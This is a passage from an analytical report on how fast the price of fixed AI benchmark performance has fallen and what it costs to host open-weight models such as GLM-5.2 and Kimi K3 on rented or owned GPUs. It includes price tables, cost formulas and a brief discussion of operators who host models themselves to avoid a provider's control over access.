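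A reduction like this also makes the lag harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be three months behind the closed frontier in general ability but much further behind in hacking, only because Moonshot chose to limit its hacking ability. Another developer with an equally capable model could choose not to. An operator who wants exploits today can also use GLM-5.3, whose weights are still available. Moonshot's decision can therefore withhold only the hacking ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had beyond GLM-5.3's, and only until someone else publishes a model with that ability.

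## What the price records show

The constant-ability price is the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Estimates of how fast it falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of this spread comes from which scores and time periods researchers chose, and whether they measured the price per token or the price of completing a test.

### Building a price series

To build a series, fix a score and go through the models in order of release. Keep each model that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it, then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices:

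ln(price) = *a* − *b* × *t*

Here *t* is the time in years, and the price falls by a factor of e^*b* each year.

For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. According to Epoch AI, each of these models was the cheapest so far to do at least as well:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
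| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 13 December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

Each price is an average that gives input tokens three times the weight of output tokens.

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. The first and last prices imply a 27-fold fall per year, while a line fitted through all six prices gives about 40-fold, the rate Epoch AI reports. Neither rate describes the path well, because the price fell 46-fold in 74 days in the spring of 2024 and then barely moved for seven months. If the series had ended in May 2024, the same method would have given about 75-fold per year.

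The result also depends on models that only just qualify. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, only 8 points below the 33% threshold. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33%. Epoch AI's scores on this benchmark differed from those of Artificial Analysis by 2.9 points on average, so a second test could easily have removed Haiku from the series.

### Epoch AI's range of estimates

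Epoch AI's study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025), applied this method to six benchmarks, with several scores on most of them. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Excluding data from before January 2024 raised the median to 200-fold.

The price of matching even a single model can fall at different rates depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI's fitted prices for matching GPT-4 fall about 16-fold a year on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and about 75-fold a year on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena.

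Very high rates often come from short periods. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025, a 33-fold fall in under eight months. Converted to a yearly rate, that is about 260-fold, but nobody observed a 260-fold fall over a year. The series contains four prices, the fewest Epoch AI accepted. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest trends would last.

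The best-known historical figure comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which documented a 280-fold fall in the cost of GPT-3.5-level ability, according to Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*. Epoch AI's data contain a matching pair of prices, $20.00 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of about 21-fold a year. The first tenfold drop took only three months because OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

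### The cost of a whole benchmark

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write so many tokens per question that a price per token understates their cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They took the prices, which run from April 2024 to November 2025, from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website.

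They then fitted the equation

ln(cost) = *c* + *d* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) − *b* × *t*

where *s* is the model's score. Because the equation includes the score, *b* describes how cost changed for models that do equally well. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares about price would choose among those:

| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
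|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | All | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall per year. The coding result is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in costs. They say their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's because they count tokens, start from a later date and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

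Epoch AI has since moved to about the same range. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and concedes that the 2025 study is not ideal evidence because it excluded reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to developers training towards the tests. In a newer example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only five million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

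I would use five- to tenfold as the general estimate for 2024 to 2026 and treat any figure above 50-fold as describing a few unusual months.

Token prices fall much more slowly when tracked by product category instead of by score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, so they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. This is compatible with the faster rates because economy models in 2026 are far more capable than those in 2023. Customers have received most of the progress as better models at a similar price.

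### Why high scores get cheaper faster

Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score. The cost of reaching the highest group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

A likely reason is that a record score is expensive at first, when only one company sells a model that reaches it, usually a large one it has not yet made efficient. Within a year, competitors reach the same score with smaller models, often by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Small models already reach low scores cheaply, so the price of those scores has little room to fall except through better hardware and software.

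An ability that only the best models have should therefore get cheaper faster than average for the first year or so. But Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents however their developers train them, which would limit how far the cost can fall. It also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than you would expect from their scores. If so, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster than the price of dependable work.

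### Separating the causes

A price can fall because hardware gets cheaper, a smaller model reaches the same score, better software serves more users on each chip, or the seller accepts a lower margin. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate some of these causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so a provider that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to one that doesn't. Prices of open-weight models should therefore stay close to the cost of running them, and declines in those prices should mostly reflect technical progress.

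The calculation has two steps. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones, and the ratio of 1.2 is a rough measure of growing competition. The study takes from earlier work by Epoch AI that hardware costs fell 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves 3.2, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress. So

5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

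The same calculation for AIME gives a factor of 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The algorithmic factor is about the same on both tests, so most of the difference between the 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold declines comes from competition, the part of the decline that open-weight models did not share.

The estimate of roughly threefold a year is less certain than this agreement suggests. Its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8, and the estimate also depends on which models are counted. When all open-weight models are counted, instead of only those that improved on earlier ones, costs on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for something else, such as speed or skills the benchmark does not test. I find that plausible, but it means the threefold rate describes the best available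 choice, not the typical open-weight model.

Research on training provides some support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the 3.2-fold rate close to the rate of efficiency gains in training language models. It also cites an older estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image classification halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

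**Hardware.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a more recent growth rate for chip performance per dollar, 49% a year since 2023. Using it instead of the older figure would lower the algorithmic estimate only from 3.2 to 3.1. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Better chips don't always make computing cheaper to rent. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, spot prices for computing in 2026 rose more than 40% from their February low because demand grew faster than supply.

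The computation needed to produce a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for it, which can be far fewer than its total. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks. The software company Druva compares Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and scores 9 on an Artificial Analysis index, with GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion and scores 51. Across the field, the number of parameters used per token has stayed between about 10 and 55 billion for two years, while total size has passed a trillion. Using fewer parameters per token reduces computation but not memory, since the unused parameters still have to be loaded.

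**Serving software.** A model normally compares each new token with everything before it, which takes a lot of computation in long tasks. GLM-5.2 compares it with only a selection of earlier tokens, and makes that selection once every four layers instead of in every layer. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports Z.ai's figure that this cuts the computation per token 2.9-fold when the text is a million tokens long. GLM-5.2 also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The large model accepts an average of 5.47 tokens per check, 20% more than GLM-5.2's predecessor.

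Software matters especially for agents, which resend their history at every step. SemiAnalysis explains that a provider saves a lot by storing each conversation's processed text and sending later requests to the machine that holds it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, though some of that gain may come from memory and networking in newer chips.

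**Margins.** Competition from open-weight models has pushed margins down since at least 2024, when the investment firm a16z listed it among the causes of falling prices. But the Dwarkesh Podcast mentions reports that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from 40% in mid-2025 to more than 80% a year later. At a 40% margin, 60 cents of each dollar of revenue goes to running the model, and at 80% only 20 cents does. Anthropic's costs could therefore have fallen by two-thirds without any change in its prices. In that case, list prices would not reflect the savings, but an operator running its own copy of an equally efficient model would get them in full.

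### The best models have not become cheaper to use

Reaching a given benchmark score gets cheaper over time, but running the best available model gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next small improvement requires a hundred times as much computing, using the best model costs ten times as much as before.

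Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores among the models that were the best value when they appeared improved about half as fast. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and coding, and it disappeared among the seven GPQA record-holders, though seven models are too few to settle the matter.

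Agents add to the cost because they work in many turns. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on Artificial Analysis' data, gives 20 to 100 turns per task. If each turn adds *k* tokens and the agent resends its whole history every time, then after *n* turns the model has read

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per turn, 20 turns require 420,000 input tokens and 100 turns require 10.1 million, so a task with five times as many turns needs 24 times as much input. At GPT-6 Astra's full input price of $10 per million tokens, the longer task would cost $101 before the model wrote anything. OpenAI charges 90% less for input it has already stored and 25% more for storing it, which brings the bill down to about $12. An operator who hosts a model without such storage loses this saving.

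A new model can offset a higher price by using fewer tokens. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol had by then, but only about 15% more per coding task. The comparison also allows a rough estimate of the cost per completed task, if one treats each model's score on the Coding Agent Index as its success rate and assumes that failures cost as much as successes:

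| Model | Cost per attempt | Score | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $6.20 | 55 | about $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7.09 | 62 | about $11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $10 | 60 | about $17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about $12 | 62 | about $19 |

By this estimate, OpenAI's newer model completed more tasks at the same cost per success. Fable 5.1 cost about 70% more than Astra for the same score. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, the two models again scored the same, but Fable 5.1 generated 78,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra.

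Like index scores, these costs are comparable only within one version of the tests. Astra's average cost per task on the Intelligence Index was $3.26 in September, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* gives $6.24 on version 5.0. The price per token had not changed, but the new tasks used more tokens.

The model with the lowest token cost per success may still be a bad choice if failures are expensive. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) priced a typical agent task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. If Claude Mythos 5 succeeds 90% of the time, a completed task costs $1.33 in tokens. If Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds 65% of the time, it costs $0.41. PitchBook also assumes that each failure costs $17, which raises the totals to about $3.20 for Mythos 5 and $9.60 for Gemini. The success rates are hypothetical, and in practice models use different numbers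 of tokens, as the comparison of Astra with Fable 5.1 shows. But the example shows why companies pay for the best models even when cheap ones are nearly as good. Someone who doesn't mind failures, perhaps because nobody checks the work or other people bear the damage, has less reason to pay more.

Spending data show that companies are nonetheless economising. American businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens by September, down from $1.15 in March, according to figures from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Part of that decline comes from customers choosing weaker models, so it doesn't measure the change in price for a fixed level of ability. The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the cost of running one agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028,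 which could happen even as tokens get cheaper if agents' token use grows faster than the price falls.

### List prices in 2026

These are developers' own prices per million tokens between June and October 2026, with the average calculated as in Epoch AI's series:

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | Open | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.17 |
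| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10 | $50 | $20 |

GPT-4 cost $37.50 on the same measure in March 2023, and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024. The price of a token from one of the best models has risen since then, and is now less than 50% below GPT-4's price three and a half years ago. Companies do cut the prices of models already on sale. N47's *The AI price collapse has only just begun* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. The next flagship then launched at a higher price than the previous one.

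Open-weight developers have raised prices too. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for Kimi K3, which has almost three times as many parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. It then charged $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5. An open-weight model near the frontier is therefore no longer necessarily cheap. The investor Tunguz calculated in July that, at nine input tokens per output token, the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

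Kimi K3.1 Pro's value for money depends on which tests are used. In October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of Astra's price per token. By that measure, it cut the constant-ability price of Astra's level fivefold per token within two months. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests. Astra scored 57 on the new set, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives K3.1 Pro a score of 46, which is below Astra's level.

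The difference between open and closed models is clearer in cost per task. The best open models are modestly cheaper than closed ones, and somewhat weaker open models are much cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.94 for Kimi K3, but only $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's September update put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price.

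At the end of July, DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at about $0.028 per task, a tenth of what models of similar ability cost, according to Willison. GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June. If the two scores come from comparable versions of the index, the cost of reaching 50 points fell to about one-eleventh in less than two months. As in the spring of 2024, a single release accounted for most of the decline expected over a year.

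## The hardware and money needed to run the weights oneself

List prices apply only to customers a company is willing to serve. A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse customers, log their requests and cut off their access, much as the developer of a closed model can. An operator who runs the weights on their own server avoids all of this, so the cost of running them matters for loss of control.

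Operators can also run the weights on rented hardware. CoreWeave, for example, lets customers upload Kimi K3's weights to its cloud, where it handles authentication and assigns the work to GPUs. Operators who rent a bare server install everything themselves, but the provider still knows who is paying and can switch the machine off. Only operators who own the hardware avoid both, and they usually pay the most to start.

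### How much memory a model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in GPU memory. The amount it needs, in bytes, is

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and operators often compress them to four. At four bits, the weights take up about 14 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model, 372 GB for a 744-billion-parameter model like GLM-5, and 1.4 TB for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

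Real files are somewhat larger, because some parts of a model stay at higher precision and the compressed parts need extra numbers to scale them. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for four-bit models, which gives about 15 GB for the smallest of these three and 400 GB for GLM-5. Kimi K3's published files come to 1.56 TB. The difference can determine which server one needs. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, notes in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that eight Nvidia B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory in total. That is enough for the simple estimate but about 25 GB too little for the actual files.

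Most of the working memory holds a cache of the text the model has already processed. Epoch AI estimates that a model of conventional design needs 6.6 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB for software. Reasoning models often reach 20,000 tokens, for which it estimates a 15 GB cache. That would reduce the largest model that fits on a 32 GB gaming card from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion.

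Newer large models need much less memory for the cache. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed cache of less than 0.3 GB for 8,500 tokens, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. The weights therefore take up most of the memory unless the operator runs many sessions at once or gives the model very long inputs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Nearly all large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. In most of its layers, GLM-5.2 has 256 specialised blocks, or experts, and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. Kimi K3 has 896 and uses 16, plus two that are always active. According to Spheron, K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of its total. But the next token may need different experts, so all the experts have to be in memory.

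The benefit is speed. When a model writes for a single user, most of the time goes into reading weights from memory, so

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The best gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, can read up to 1.8 TB per second from its memory, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026). For an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, the card must read all 15 GB of weights for every token, which limits it to about 120 tokens per second. For a mixture-of-experts model of similar size that uses three billion parameters per token, it reads less than 2 GB, so the limit is around 1,000 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, but the mixture-of-experts model is still much faster.

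Reading so few weights per token also makes slower, cheaper memory usable. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes keeping K3 in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server, with a GPU to help. Such a server can read roughly 400 GB per second, which would limit K3 to 7 to 15 tokens per second, depending on how much of the always-active part fits on the GPU. Over a month, that is 20 to 40 million tokens, enough for one slow agent. Another Hugging Face user reports linking 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop computers, though K3 was not yet running on them.

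### What compression costs

Compressing a finished model to four bits means rounding every weight to one of 16 levels, the most that four bits can represent, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. The rounding usually reduces accuracy a little. Going well below four bits reduces it more, and Epoch AI warns of significant losses in output quality. Most published benchmark scores come from the developer's own version, so an operator who compresses a model further may get slightly worse results than those scores. The loss probably matters most in long agent tasks.

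Kimi K3 mostly avoids this problem. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained it with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model had already adapted to the rounding before release. GLM-5.2's released weights are 16-bit, so its files total about 1.5 TB, nearly as much as K3's, although it has only about a quarter as many parameters. An operator can shrink the files to about 400 GB by rounding the weights to four bits, or to about 750 GB with less rounding, at eight bits.

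Compression also makes a model faster because the chip has fewer bytes to read. The gain depends on the chip and the number format. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300 and RTX 5090, can calculate directly with four-bit numbers, while the older H100 and H200 must first convert them to a longer format. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* found that switching from an older four-bit format to the chip's native one, on the same B200 chips, reduced the cost of a million tokens from $0.397 to $0.154.

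### Renting or buying the GPUs

Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that cloud providers post publicly. At the median on-demand prices of November 2026, these set-ups would hold the three sizes of model at four bits:

| Model | Hardware | GPU memory | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.72 | $530 |
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | Four H200s | 564 GB | $18 | $13,500 |
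| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | $37 | $26,900 |
| Kimi K3 | Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | $75 | $54,400 |
| Kimi K3 | Sixteen B200s | 3,072 GB | $128 | $93,300 |

Four H200s leave about 160 GB free for GLM's working memory, which should be enough for a handful of agents. The cloud company Lambda recommends at least eight B200s for GLM-5.1, which is the same size. A business with many users would want the extra memory, but a small operator could probably do without it.

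A small operator with $20,000 a month can therefore run a GLM-5-class model around the clock, but not Kimi K3. That budget would rent the K3 server for 268 hours a month, or about 11 days, which may be enough for someone who needs the model only for a particular job.

Rental prices vary widely, so shopping around can save a lot of money. The median H100 costs $3.92 an hour, but one provider in Sarı's index, Lium, charges $1.79. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists an eight-H100 server on Google Cloud at $88.49 an hour, or about $11 per GPU. Spot capacity, which the provider can take back at any time, costs a little over half the on-demand price. In mid-November, Spheron offered eight B300s this way for $53.92 an hour, which would bring the cost of running K3 down to $39,400 a month. But each GPU holds a different part of the model, so losing one stops the model until the operator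 finds a replacement and reloads the weights.

GPUs may also be hard to get. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high prices and almost no availability in early 2026. In November, Sarı confirmed that only 10% of B300 listings and 15% of B200 listings were available, compared with 35% for the RTX 5090. The median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 two years later, though newer and more powerful chips joined the group in the meantime.

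Buying a server is cheaper than renting one in the long run. IntuitionLabs cites estimates of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight B200s. At the rents above, the purchase price equals 12 to 16 months of rent for the H200 server and 9 to 11 months for the B200 server, not counting electricity or space. Kimi K3 would need two B200 servers, for $800,000 to $1 million. Either kind of server draws more than ten kilowatts and is very loud, so it is hard to run in a flat. An RTX 5090 costs $2,000 to $2,500 and fits in a desktop computer.

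AMD's MI355X is an alternative to the B300. Eight MI355Xs have as much memory as eight B300s, and AMD publishes instructions for running K3 on them. But SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* measured the MI355X's throughput per chip at about a quarter of the B300's.

### From hourly rent to cost per token

For hardware that is always busy,

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

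A server that rents for $20 an hour costs $2.78 per million tokens if it produces 2,000 tokens per second, but $111 per million if it runs a single stream at 50 tokens per second. For the same hardware and rent, the cost per token depends on how many streams the operator can keep running at once.

Extra streams are cheap because they share the work of reading the weights. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GPUs serving *B* users. In theory, producing 1,000 tokens for every user takes about

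868 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds, and each user's cache adds half a millisecond. Going from 100 users to 800 raises the time from 918 milliseconds to 1,268, so the rack produces eight times as many tokens in 38% more time. Beyond about 870 users, calculation becomes the bottleneck and adding users no longer increases throughput. Real hardware is less efficient than this, but it also benefits from serving many users at once.

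Measured speeds lead to a very wide range of costs at Sarı's median rents:

| Model | Hardware | Sessions at once | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Eight B200s | About 50 | 2,480 | $7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Eight B300s | 64 | 2,073 | $10 |
| Kimi K3 | Eight B300s | About 9 | 510 | $40 |
| Kimi K3 | Eight B300s | 1 | 220 | $94 |
| Kimi K3 | Thirty-two H100s | 4 | 14 | $2,500 |

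The GLM-5 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200*, which counts input and output together, in a ratio of eight to one. Spheron measured K3.1 Pro and cites the H100 result. The nine-session speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, and the single-session speed comes from Morph's *InferenceX, explained*. Small differences between rows mean little, because the tests used inputs of different lengths and the two SemiAnalysis tests of K3 replayed real coding sessions with very long histories.

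The H100 row shows that a model can fit into memory and still run poorly. Thirty-two H100s have more memory than eight B300s, but every GPU needs its own copy of the parts that are always active, so each H100 holds about 60 GB of weights and has only a few gigabytes left for sessions. The four servers also have to exchange data constantly, and the chips must convert the four-bit weights. The set-up Spheron cites used a slower variant of the H100. A faster variant should do somewhat better, but it would still be a poor way to run K3.

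SemiAnalysis publishes much lower costs, such as $0.17 per million tokens for GLM-5 and $0.10 for Kimi K3. One reason is that these figures cover all tokens, including input the server has already stored, which makes up most of a coding agent's tokens. The other is that SemiAnalysis assumes $1.73 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, depending on the chip and the buyer. The lowest rates are what a very large cloud company pays to own the chips. Someone renting a single server at the posted median pays three to five times as much.

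A busy server can compete with the developer's own service on price. At GLM-5.2's list prices, a million tokens in that ratio of eight to one cost $1.73, while the rented B200s would process them for about $0.80. Renting therefore saves money only if the B200s are busy more than 46% of the time, with about 50 sessions running whenever they are. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented B300s costs about the same as the $10 Moonshot charges per million output tokens, although Moonshot charges separately for input.

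An operator with only a few agents pays far more to host them than to use the developer's service. One agent producing 220 tokens per second all month would write about 580 million tokens. Moonshot would charge $5,800 for that output at K3.1 Pro's price, plus a charge for input, while the B300 server costs $54,400 for the month. If nine agents share the server, each costs about $8 an hour. People with ordinary uses will therefore rarely host a large model themselves unless they have confidential data or a lot of steady work. Those who host at a small scale, including anyone whom hosting companies would refuse, are paying extra for privacy or independence.

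This penalty is smaller for small models. An RTX 5090 is so cheap to rent that even a single stream, at the card's theoretical limit of 120 tokens per second, costs about $1.70 per million tokens. A budget of $20,000 a month could rent 38 of these cards, each running its own copy of a 27-billion-parameter model. The usefulness of those copies depends on how far models of that size trail closed ones.

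### Models that fit on a consumer GPU

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. They set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and raised it to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. They then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models over time and another to those of the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the lines in months:

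| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LMArena (people's votes) | 12.4 |

Individual models fit this range. Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, ten months after a version of GPT-4 that scored 31%. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. In July 2025, an updated Qwen3 with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, one point above o1, which had come out just under eight months earlier.

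The real lag was probably longer. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, and the lag was longest on LMArena, which has no fixed questions to train on. Part of the progress came from the larger card, which raised the size limit by more than 40%, so someone who kept an RTX 4090 would have seen a longer lag. The size limits also assume a context of 8,000 tokens, which is enough for an exam question but not for most agent work.

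The evidence from 2026 is thinner and less consistent. The most impressive small model in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, released in February. Its developers report that it roughly matches Claude Sonnet 4.5, released only four months earlier, on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. But it has 80 billion parameters and took 51 GB of memory when Raschka ran it, so it needs two RTX 5090s or a computer with plenty of ordinary memory. It uses only three billion parameters per token, which should keep it reasonably fast on either setup. It is also a specialised coding model, and coding is where open-weight models do best.

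Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval after 23 months. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises that models had largely mastered long before then, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

Agents may take considerably longer to fit on home hardware. In mid-2026, Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which was three to six months behind the closed frontier when it came out. If Osman is right, one gaming card will be able to run a model that matches the closed models of early 2026 around the end of 2027, nearly two years after them. This is the forecast of one engineer, who is an enthusiast for running models at home.

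Epoch AI's finding therefore probably still holds for short questions, and perhaps for coding on two cards. For long agent tasks, a lag of one to two years seems more likely, partly because agents need memory to hold long histories and partly because very small models may not make good agents.

### The best open-weight models are getting larger

The first open-weight model to come near the frontier was Llama 2 70B, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Three years later, the largest had 40 times as many parameters:

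| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 38 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 220 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 360 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 540 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB |

That is growth of about 3.4-fold a year, while the memory of a top eight-GPU server grew only 3.6-fold in total between the H100 and the B300. At four bits, Llama 2 70B fits on two RTX 4090s, which now rent for about $1 an hour together. Kimi K3 needs a server that rents for $75 an hour. So hosting the best open-weight model, once within a hobbyist's budget, now costs more than most small operators can afford to sustain.

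The hardware requirement does not rise steadily. Z.ai doubled the size of its flagship from 355 to 744 billion parameters between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, then kept it there. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from further training. It also reports that Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3 in August. By that measure, in the 32 days between the release of K3's weights and GLM-5.3's, the smallest set-up in the rent table that could run a model of K3's ability fell from eight B300s to four H200s, and the monthly rent fell from $54,400 to $13,500.

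One index can't show that the two models are equal at everything, and K3's larger size may still matter for some kinds of work. But smaller models have caught up with larger ones in other cases too. Step 3.5 Flash, a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, scored slightly higher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 in benchmarks that Raschka cites. At four bits, it needs about 106 GB, compared with 362 GB for DeepSeek V3.2.

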